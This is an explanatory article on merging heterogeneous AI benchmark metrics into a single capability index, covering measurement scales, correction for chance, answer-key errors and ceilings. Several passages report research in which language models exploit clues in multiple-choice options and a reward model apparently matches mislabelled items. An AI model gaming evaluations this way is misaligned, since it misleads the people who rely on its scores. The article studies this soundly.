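# Combining Different AI Benchmark Metrics into a Single Capability Index

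## What a capability index combines, and why its ingredients have no common unit

A capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or sentences to sort into categories, together with a rule for scoring the model's answers. This rule, called the metric, produces a number such as the share of questions the model got right. Some indexes take a plain average of a model's benchmark scores, while others, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combine them with a more elaborate statistical method.

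Once the leading models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, the scores no longer separate them, and developers move on to harder tests. Someone comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 may therefore find few tests that are informative about both. An index can help with that comparison, but it has to combine different kinds of numbers. Some are percentages, others are correlations or errors in hours or degrees, and the scores themselves don't determine how much of one is worth how much of another.

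### The main families of metric

In classification, a model sorts items into classes. With two classes, say "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase", every answer is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN) or a true negative (TN). Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The F1 score leaves out the true negatives, so it suits searches for something rare. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the model's labels and the correct ones.

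$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The same behaviour can earn very different scores on these three. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, describe a collection of sentence pairs from the news of which 68% are paraphrases. On a test set with that balance, a program that labels every pair a paraphrase, without reading any of them, gets an accuracy of 0.68, an F1 of 0.81 and an MCC of 0. (The MCC formula gives 0/0 here, which statisticians by convention count as zero.)

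Even metrics with the same name can measure different quantities. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models, gives the example of "accuracy", which is the share of all questions answered correctly in one task and the share of valid answers that are correct in another. A model that gives 80 valid answers to 100 questions, 60 of them right, scores 60% under the first definition and 75% under the second.

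Ranking tasks ask a model to put items in order. For search engines the usual metric is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives credit for each relevant result and shrinks the credit with distance from the top. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, applies the standard definition to the first ten results:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{\text{IDCG}}\sum_{i=0}^{9} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+2)}$$

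Here $rel_i$ is 1 if the result at position $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and IDCG is the sum for the best possible order. If only one result is relevant, moving it from second place to first raises the score from 0.63 to 1, while moving it from tenth to ninth raises it from 0.29 to 0.30.

Where the correct answer is itself a complete ordering, the Spearman correlation compares it with the model's. With $n$ items, no ties, and $d_i$ for the gap between the two ranks of item $i$:

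$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a model has ranked ten items perfectly, swapping two neighbours lowers the score by 0.012, while swapping the first and last items lowers it by 0.98.

Regression tasks ask for a quantity, such as a temperature or a delivery time. The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives the typical size of the model's misses, and R squared compares those misses with the ones that a constant guess at the average $\bar{y}$ would make:

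$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2} \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

R squared has no units, but it depends on how much the test data vary. If a model predicts temperatures with an RMSE of 2 degrees, its R squared is 0.96 in a city where temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and 0.36 in a city where the standard deviation is 2.5 degrees.

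| Metric | Range | Better | What a change of 0.01 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 to 1 | higher | one more right answer per 100 items |
| F1 | 0 to 1 | higher | no fixed number of items; it depends on how many positives there are and how many the model already finds |
| MCC | −1 to 1 | higher | no fixed number of items; it depends on the balance of classes |
| nDCG@10 | 0 to 1 | higher | a sliver of a step near the top of the list, or almost a whole step near the bottom |
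| Spearman | −1 to 1 | higher | less than one exchange of neighbours in a list of ten, hundreds of them in a list of a hundred |
| RMSE | 0 upwards, no limit | lower | 0.01 of whatever unit the target has |
| R squared | no lower limit, up to 1 | higher | 1% of the variance in that particular test set |

### Which statements survive a change of units

In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring from measuring and complain that AI leaderboards offer "scores without scales". The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score. People trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat.

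The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, the numbers show only order, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. An interval scale allows only multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so equal differences stay equal. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and allows only multiplying by a positive constant. A statistic suits a scale if it remains valid under the allowed changes, so medians suit ordinal scales, while means require at least an interval scale.

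Measurement theorists therefore call a statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of units. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives the example "A mouse weighs more than an elephant", which is meaningful even though it is false, because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. The paper's example of a statement that fails the test uses the official sweetness grades of sparkling wine, an ordinal scale. If each grade is numbered by the upper limit of its sugar range, five bottles from one winery average 14.6 and five from another average 14.2. Squaring the numbers keeps the grades in the same order but changes the averages to 305.8 and 534.2, so the second winery now has the higher average. The same winery has the higher median both times.

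Not everyone accepts that scale types should determine which statistics are used. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use the scheme today ignore its classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, attributes much of the disagreement to different aims, since some people measure to represent real relations among things and others only to predict. If the aim is prediction, forecasting well justifies an index largely regardless of its scale type.

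Ferrante and colleagues argue that the search metric nDCG is not an interval scale, so comparing systems by their average nDCG is unsafe. When they replaced seven common search metrics with versions whose possible values are equally spaced, the conclusion about whether two systems differ significantly changed in about 25% of cases on average. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that a metric is sound as long as there is an external reason for each of its values. A university can average its professors' salaries even though academic ranks are only ordinal, because it actually pays those amounts. Similarly, Moffat argues, a search metric is sound if its values represent how useful a page of results is to a user.

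Moffat's condition seems the right one for capability indices, though it is demanding. A single metric designed for a clear user can meet it. For an average across several metrics, the outside reason must also cover the rate of exchange between them, and a plain average provides no such reason.

### A change of units that reverses a ranking

Suppose two models take three tests for a courier company. They classify parcels, scored by accuracy; order parcels by urgency, scored by Spearman correlation; and predict delivery times, scored by root-mean-square error (RMSE). Lower error is better, so the RMSE enters the average of the three scores as a negative number.

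| | Accuracy | Spearman | RMSE in hours | Average | RMSE in minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 30 | −9.50 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.317 | 27 | −8.53 |

Model A has the higher average when errors are measured in hours, but model B has the higher average when they are measured in minutes, even though the models' answers are the same. The two tie when the unit is exactly half an hour, and B leads with any shorter unit. The statement "A has the higher average" therefore fails the test of meaningfulness, while "B predicts delivery times better than A" passes because it is true in any unit.

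A plain average implicitly sets how much of one metric makes up for a loss in another, and that rate depends on the units. If errors are in hours, a model can make up for one lost point of accuracy (0.01) by cutting its delivery error by 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. If errors are in minutes, it needs to cut only 0.6 seconds. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove for indices that rank countries that the weights in a weighted sum are rates of substitution between the variables, whatever the builders intended them to be. People usually choose weights to express importance, but unlike importance, rates of substitution change with the units. In their example, one percentage point of protected species trades against 100 million euros of national income. If income is restated per head, its weight has to change drastically to keep the same trade-off.

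Rescaling metrics before averaging them can make the result the same whether time is measured in hours or minutes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) combines mixed metrics by setting the worst and best values among the entries to 0 and 1, flipping metrics where lower is better, and averaging. However, the spread among the entries now affects how much a given difference in each metric counts, as the choice of unit did before, and a single very weak newcomer can change that spread. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, averages ranks instead of raw values. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) rescales its metrics but cautions that this alone does not make them fully comparable, so the averages are best read as descriptive summaries.

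### The mixed average in GLUE

AI benchmarks have long averaged different metrics together. GLUE, a set of nine English language tasks that Wang and colleagues released in 2018, used accuracy for most tasks, accuracy and F1 for two paraphrase tasks, the Matthews correlation for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and Pearson and Spearman correlations for rating how similar two sentences are. (Pearson compares the ratings themselves, and Spearman compares their ranks.) The team multiplied every score by 100, averaged the metrics within any task that had more than one, and ranked systems on the leaderboard by their unweighted average over the nine tasks.

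One of the weaker systems, which averages word vectors, got 58.9 overall. It scored 0.0 on grammaticality, where zero is the Matthews value for uninformed guessing. Its score on a task about what pronouns refer to was 65.1, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. No system beat that figure, and Wang and colleagues entered it for all of them. Showing no skill therefore added nothing to the average through the first task but 7.2 points through the second. Correction for chance is meant to remove this mismatch.

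The choice of scale could also change which system scored higher. A network that used ELMo word representations and trained on each task separately averaged 66.4, just ahead of GenSen, a pre-trained sentence encoder, at 66.2. But GLUE reports correlations on a scale from −100 to 100 and accuracies on a scale from 0 to 100. Rescaling the correlations to 0-to-100, by adding 100 and halving, puts GenSen ahead by 72.4 to 72.2. Adding 100 helps both systems equally, but halving shrinks the ELMo network's large lead on grammaticality. Neither scale is the correct one, and a gap of 0.2 points is small enough that the choice between them can reverse it.

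### Two senses of "incommensurable"

People who call such metrics incommensurable may mean either that the metrics lack a common unit or that there is no agreed trade-off between them. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013), a survey of the idea in philosophy, recommends reserving the word for the first sense. The philosopher David Wiggins described the second, writing of values for which there is "no general way in which A and B trade off" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*).

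Better data or statistics can ease the lack of a common unit, which is a measurement problem, but how much of one metric to trade for another depends on values. A courier company may accept five points less accuracy in sorting parcels for three minutes off its delivery forecasts, while a customs office may refuse, even if they agree on every fact about the two models. Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, argues that different metrics belong to different objectives, so forcing them into one unit always discards something. Any formula that combines several scores into one number still implies a rate of exchange between them, possibly one that nobody chose.

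Models can still be compared. Chang stresses that two things can have an order without a common unit. If one model beats another on every benchmark in a set, it ranks higher under any positive weights and in any units. The rate of exchange matters when each model wins on at least one benchmark, as A and B do in the courier example.

### What an index is for

How much an index has to assume depends on its use. If it is used only to rank models, users just have to accept how it weighs a gain on one metric against a loss on another. The gaps between models' scores can be arbitrary, because only the order matters.

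A claim that AI improved faster in one year than in the year before compares two differences, so it is meaningful only on an interval scale, where equal differences represent equal improvements. Stretching the upper end of an ordinal scale makes progress appear to accelerate even though the models haven't changed. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

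Using an index to trigger safeguards places the heaviest demands on it. A developer or regulator commits to act once a model reaches a certain level, so that level has to keep its meaning as new models and benchmarks are added, and it has to track the particular ability that makes a model dangerous. Epoch AI warns that ECI values mean nothing in isolation and may shift slightly as new results come in. It also notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. A model specialised in breaking into computer networks could therefore stay below a general threshold that a harmless all-round model crosses.

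## Setting the zero point: correction for chance

A raw score of 62% is a weaker result on a test with two options per question than on one with four, because blind guessing scores 50% on the first and 25% on the second. Averaging raw scores, as GLUE did, therefore gives credit for guessing. *PoETa v2* (2025), a suite of Portuguese benchmarks, gives the example of a model that answers at random and averages 12.5%, from 25% on a four-option test and about 0% on open-ended questions. Correction for chance rescales each score so that the chance baseline, the score of a system with no relevant ability, becomes 0.

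### The formula and its assumption

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks uniformly at random among the options on the rest. If a guess succeeds with probability $c$, the model's expected score $s$ is

$$s = k + (1-k)\,c \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

With four answer options, a raw score of 62% becomes (0.62 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.49. With two, it becomes (0.62 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.24. A perfect score stays at 1 in both cases.

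The formula comes from school testing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the older version, $R - W/(C-1)$, where $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong answers and $C$ the number of options. Someone who guesses on all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of $10 - 30/3 = 0$. If a test-taker answers every question, dividing this score by the number of questions gives the formula above. The school version counts blank answers as neither right nor wrong, whereas AI benchmarks usually count them as wrong.

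The correction also magnifies noise. Because $c$ is a constant, dividing by $1-c$ multiplies a score's standard error (the typical size of its random error) by $1/(1-c)$. On a test of 198 questions, a raw score of 62% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which the correction raises to 4.6 points if each question has four options and 6.9 if each has two. The gap between two models grows by the same factor, so the statistical significance of a difference on one benchmark doesn't change.

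Frary notes that when nobody leaves a question blank, corrected scores are a linear transformation of raw ones, so the correction can't change the order of test-takers on a single test. It can change the order in an average over several tests. Subtracting $c$ lowers every model by the same amount, but dividing by $1-c$ gives open-ended benchmarks a weight of 1, four-option benchmarks 1.33 and two-option benchmarks 2. If model A leads by 3 points on an open-ended benchmark and model B leads by 2 points on a two-option benchmark, A has the higher raw average and B the higher corrected one. The know-or-guess assumption justifies these weights, because under that assumption one more point on a two-option test represents two more points of knowledge.

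### Chance values for different metrics

For many metrics, the chance value is not 1 divided by the number of options. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting random performance only to developers who state it for every task.

| Metric | Strategy without skill | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $C$ options | guess uniformly | $1/C$ |
| Accuracy, unbalanced classes | always give the most common answer | share of that answer |
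| AUC | score the items at random | 0.5 |
| Matthews, Spearman | answer without regard to the truth | 0 |
| F1 | always answer yes | $2p/(1+p)$, with $p$ the share of positives |
| nDCG@10 | put the results in random order | depends on the list |
| R squared | predict the average | 0 |
| RMSE | a baseline model that somebody has to choose | the baseline's own error |
| Success rate on agent tasks | do nothing | usually near 0 |

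AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random scores give an AUC of 0.5. The Matthews and Spearman correlations are already 0 at chance, so the correction leaves them unchanged.

F1 is harder to correct for chance. If a fraction $p$ of the items are positive, a program that answers yes at random with probability $q$ gets an F1 of about $2pq/(p+q)$. This is highest when $q$ is 1, so the natural baseline is always answering yes. That baseline scores 0.18 when 10% of the items are positive, 0.67 when half are, and 0.81 on GLUE's paraphrase set, where 68% are. An F1 of 0.75 would therefore become 0.69, 0.25 or −0.31 after correction, respectively.

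For search results, a random order scores above zero whenever a relevant result lands near the top. With a single relevant result, the expected nDCG@10 of a random order is 0.45 in a list of ten and 0.045 in a list of a hundred. For lists longer than ten, scoring the whole list instead of the first ten places raises this baseline. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that standard nDCG, computed over the whole list, approaches 1 for any ranking method as the list grows. The builder of an index therefore has to compute the baseline from the actual lists.

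R squared has a natural zero, which is the score for always predicting the average, but it has no lower limit. A model that always predicts a value three standard deviations above the average scores −9, enough to cancel perfect scores on nine other benchmarks.

RMSE has no built-in zero point. If the chosen baseline model has an error of $b$, the corrected score is $1 - \text{RMSE}/b$, which is the same in hours and in minutes. This solves the unit problem in the courier example, but the choice of baseline now determines how much a given change in error counts relative to the other metrics. A model with an error of 0.5 hours scores 0.50 against a baseline of 1 hour and 0.17 against one of 0.6 hours. Two scores can also differ between the endpoints even if both give 0 to the baseline and 1 to perfect predictions. If the 1-hour baseline is a constant guess at the average, R squared has the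 same endpoints as the corrected score, but it gives the same model 0.75 instead of 0.50.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can rarely succeed by luck, so a floor of 0 is a reasonable guess, though still worth checking. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of such agents, an agent that sent a fixed reply and used no tools succeeded on 0 of 397 tasks. But *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. In some tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that handles bookings well but grants every refund fails those tasks, and could even score below the one that does nothing. Because the 38% is a floor for inactive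 agents, it is a poor substitute for a guessing rate.

### Partial knowledge and clues in the options

The psychometrician Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible". Test-takers often know enough to rule out some options. In Frary's example, someone eliminates one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. The expected result is 5 right and 10 wrong, which gives 1⅔ points after correction even though the person knows none of the answers. A corrected score therefore does not estimate how many questions someone could answer without seeing the options.

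*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested the assumption on 27 language models and 15 benchmarks. If models only knew or guessed, their corrected multiple-choice scores would equal their scores on the same questions without options. For nearly every model, the corrected scores were higher. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. With four options, guessing can add at most 25 points, and only for a model that knows nothing. Some models worked out a wrong answer and then picked the nearest option, but among reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, this accounted for only about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without.

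Models can even find the right option without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three datasets, and the models beat the most-common-answer baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia scores up to 9.0% above random guessing on science exams.

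*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. The last column below applies the standard correction to the model's scores.

| Benchmark | Uniform guessing | Options only | Options only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
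| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

MMLU is a broad exam with four options per question. MMLU-Pro raised the number to ten with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered the guessing rate. But the extra options seem to give away more about the answers, so a system that sees only the answer options, not the questions, scores higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

The options-only score could serve as the zero point instead. Raising the baseline from 10% to 41% lowers the corrected score for a raw 80% on MMLU-Pro from 0.78 to 0.66. But Chandak and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it can also read the question, so the higher baseline may well overcorrect. Reporting several baselines seems better. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports the chance level and a baseline that never reads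 the question. It also includes a test that pairs each question with another question's options, on which a model that relies on the question should fall to chance.

Unbalanced answers cause the same problem. On GLUE's pronoun task, always giving the most common answer is right 65.1% of the time. Correcting for a uniform guess of 50% still leaves this strategy with a score of 0.30, and only a baseline of 65.1% brings it to 0. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a study of how models recognise emotions in speech, adds a baseline equal to the accuracy of random answers drawn in the same proportions as the model's. If 60% of the clips are happy and the model answers "happy" 80% of the time, this baseline is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. It helps to diagnose a single model, but on a leaderboard it could give two models with equal accuracy different corrected scores.

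### Scores below chance

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Epoch AI ran it 16 times on each of several models, and some averaged below the 25% baseline. Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15%, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. Bad luck can't explain so large a shortfall over so many runs. The cause was formatting, because the scoring program gives no points for an answer that isn't in the required format. A model that guessed every time but formatted only 60% of its answers correctly would average 15%. The correction turns 15% into −0.13 and 13% into −0.16.

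*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university mathematics questions, avoids the problem by computing the probability the model assigns to each option and counting the most probable one as its answer. Another remedy is to treat unreadable answers as blanks, as school formula scoring would, which returns a guessing model with badly formatted answers to a score of 0. But someone who wants to build software on the model may prefer to count unreadable answers as wrong, because they would cause trouble in the software too.

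False beliefs also push scores below chance. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, showed that misinformation always lowers the expected score below that of complete ignorance. A model that has learned a popular myth and always chooses it gets 0% on questions where random guessing would average 25%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, corrects for chance and keeps the negative scores that result. A right answer adds 1 point, and a wrong one subtracts a third of a point with four options or a whole point with two.

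Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranked open models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The second version, from 2024, set negative scores to 0 (Hugging Face documentation, *Scores Normalization*). This truncation biases averages upwards because unlucky guesses no longer offset lucky ones. On 100 two-option questions, a model that guesses at random has an expected corrected score of 0 before truncation and 0.04 after it.

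Truncation can also decide which model wins. The blog post that announced the new version, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, defends the correction with two imaginary models. Applying the leaderboard's formula to them gives these averages:

| | Open-ended | Two-option | Raw average | Corrected, negatives set to 0 | Corrected, negatives kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
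| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 5 | −5 |

Model B comes out ahead only because Hugging Face sets below-chance scores to 0, on the grounds that 52 is almost a random score and 40 is an unlucky one. Whether 40% is bad luck depends on the length of the test. A guesser scores that low or lower about 3% of the time on 100 questions and practically never on 1,000. On a long test, the low score must have some other cause, such as formatting or false beliefs, and setting it to 0 hides the problem.

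### How leaderboards and indices apply the correction

BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, made this kind of rescaling common. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) gives its formula as (raw − low)/(high − low), where the low score can be the score from random guessing. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) uses the metric with 0 standing for random guessing and 100 for human experts, and scores may be negative.

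*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, uses the same formula but sets "low" to the worst result among the entries, so 0 marks the worst entry rather than chance performance. If the lowest AUC among the entries is 0.90, a model with that AUC gets a 0, the same score that correction for chance would give a random guesser.

The second Open LLM Leaderboard corrected each subtask separately before averaging. In the documentation's example, raw scores of 70% on a subtask with two answer options, 40% on one with five and 60% on one with three become 40, 25 and 40, for an average of 35. Hugging Face kept the floor at 0 for the two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks that had open-ended answers. The mathematics test and MMLU-Pro looked hardest by raw averages, but after correction the hardest were the mathematics test and GPQA. Most models' scores on GPQA were close to the guessing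 rate, so the correction reduced them to nearly 0.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 competition in choosing training data for language models, called the corrected score "centred accuracy" and averaged it over 22 tasks, including any negative scores. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it used a baseline of 62%, the score for always answering yes. A model that scored 55% on BoolQ therefore got −0.18, instead of the 0.10 it would have got with a baseline of 50%.

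Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing is at 0 before fitting the ECI's statistical model, although a model of this kind can also estimate the guessing floor from the data. When Epoch has results for an AI model at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, it keeps the highest score on each benchmark, which raises the score a guesser could expect. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate that the best of ten random guessers on 100 two-option questions averages 57.5%, which the usual correction turns into 0.15. They also ran six small language models on 16 BIG-bench tasks with up to 200 prompts each and took the best result across prompts. Of the best results that beat ordinary chance, 22% did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers. The effect on the ECI is probably negligible for leading models, which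 score far above chance on most multiple-choice tests, but it could inflate weak models' scores on small benchmarks.

### Effects on rankings

There is little direct evidence on how much the correction changes real rankings. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher models, subtracted the chance score on 62 BIG-bench tasks. The broad pattern of results stayed the same, though the adjusted scores correlated better with model size. But the report only subtracted $c$, without dividing by $1-c$, and subtraction alone can't reorder models that answered the same questions.

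The news report *Challenging Human-Level Models* gives a larger number for the change of the Open LLM Leaderboard, when some models moved by as many as 59 places. Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks at the same time, so this number doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

Studies of shortcuts differ on whether they affect model rankings. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested 10 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the models' ranks. Chandak and colleagues found that several models' ranks changed significantly when the models had to write their own answers. Both results can hold if models exploit clues about equally well but differ in how much harder they find it to produce an answer than to recognise one. No choice of $c$ can correct for that difference, because it subtracts the same amount from every model's score.

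Index builders can at least limit the correction's effect through their choice of benchmarks. If every benchmark has open-ended answers or at least four options, and no unskilled strategy beats uniform guessing, the weights $1/(1-c)$ lie between 1 and 1.33. The correction can then reverse the ranking of two models only if their raw averages are close, or if each model has large leads on different benchmarks that partly offset each other.

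## Setting the top: label errors, noise ceilings and human reference scores

Correction for chance leaves a perfect score at 1, but on many benchmarks even a flawless model would score lower. Some answer keys contain errors, human ratings used as ground truth are noisy, and people who judge search results overlook relevant pages. An index builder who can estimate the highest attainable score, called the ceiling, can set the top of the scale there. Other builders use a reference score instead, such as a human expert's.

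### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a share $e$ of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a model can solve a share $k$ of the problems. If the model never matches a wrong key, and the problems with wrong keys are no harder than the rest, its expected score $s$ is

$$s = (1-e)\,k \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad k = \frac{s}{1-e}$$

Epoch AI makes this correction in the ECI for benchmarks with a known error rate. One of them is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch developed with funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped another 12.

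For results on the old version of FrontierMath, the ECI uses error rates of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4. A raw score of 54% on the lower tiers therefore becomes 0.54/0.57, or about 95%. Without the correction, a model with that score would seem to have almost half the benchmark left to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro a raw score of 38% on these tiers, which becomes 67%. Its standard error grows from 3 points to 5 because dividing magnifies noise, as it does in correction for chance.

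The result is sensitive to the estimate of $e$. A month before the revision, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* estimated that about a third of the problems had fatal errors, based on an AI-assisted review that people had not yet checked. With that estimate, the same raw score of 54% would have become 81%.

On multiple-choice tests, a guesser can match a wrong key as easily as a right one. If a guess matches the key with probability $c$, the two corrections combine into one formula:

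$$s = (1-e)\,k + (1-k)\,c \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-e-c}$$

If each question has four options and 10% of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores 90%, which the formula turns into 1. Correcting for chance first and then dividing by 0.9 would give only 0.96.

### When models match wrong keys

FrontierMath nearly meets the assumption that no model matches a wrong key, because its answers are often long integers or formulas that a model is unlikely to produce by chance. One public problem had a faulty statement. Several models found the right answer to the problem as written, 281718171540, but the key had a different answer.

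The assumption is less reliable when a model only has to choose between options. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined several benchmarks that ask which of two or more responses is better. One reward model (a model trained to grade the answers of other models) agreed with 78% of the labels the paper had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suspect that this model had either seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to one benchmark.

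On a test with 10% wrong keys, a model that matches 78% of them gains 7.8 points in raw score. If its true accuracy is 95%, its score after division by 0.9 is 1.04. A rescaled score above 1 is therefore a useful warning that either the model matches wrong keys or the estimate of $e$ is too high.

Dividing by $1-e$ also multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so it can't change their order on that benchmark, but correcting the answer key can. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested systems on picking the dictionary sense of a word in context. It scored each system's answers to 4,861 items against the original labels and two successive corrections. Large language models gained the most. Systems trained specifically for the task gained little from the latest correction, because most of their remaining errors were on other items.

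Finally, the faulty problems may be harder than the rest. In January 2026 Epoch repaired the statement of one Tier 4 problem and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its high setting solved it. One problem is weak evidence, but the bias could be large. A model that solves 80% of the sound problems and would solve 50% of the faulty ones after repair would score 0.67 on a fully repaired benchmark, but dividing its original score by 0.57 gives 0.80.

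### Why harder tests can have lower ceilings

When a benchmark becomes too easy, builders often make a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. This filter also collects label errors, because even a good model fails an item whose label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measures this effect on ImageNet, a photo-classification benchmark whose 50,000 validation images have been relabelled twice. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of the images, but for 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the main test got wrong. The filter keeps about a fifth of the mislabelled images and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

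Only 11% of the surviving images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, the kind a builder of a hard test wants. Many of the others had a wrong label or showed several objects.

Careful human selection seems to reduce label errors. After the images for ImageNet-A were filtered, annotators picked out the clear ones. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, by contrast, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) checked images on which two strong models agree and found that the benchmarks derived from ImageNet had 1.7 to 5.8 times its error rate.

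The simple division also fails badly on ImageNet-Hard, where 32% of the labels are wrong. Dividing by 0.68 would raise every score by 47%, but when Guo scored models against the objects annotators had found in each image, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point. Probably either the mislabelled images are hard under any label or the models match some of the wrong labels. In both cases, a repaired answer key, when available, is a better choice for an index than a correction factor.

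### Audits of benchmarks

Checking every answer by hand is expensive, so auditors increasingly use AI models to find suspicious items. Land and Bikel's method flags questions on which stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones. It flagged 874 items when applied to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. These percentages may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models. A mistake that strong models share would therefore count as an error in the key.

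Some of the errors in later benchmarks came unchanged from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from MMLU-Pro. An index that includes both an original dataset and a benchmark derived from it therefore counts the same errors more than once.

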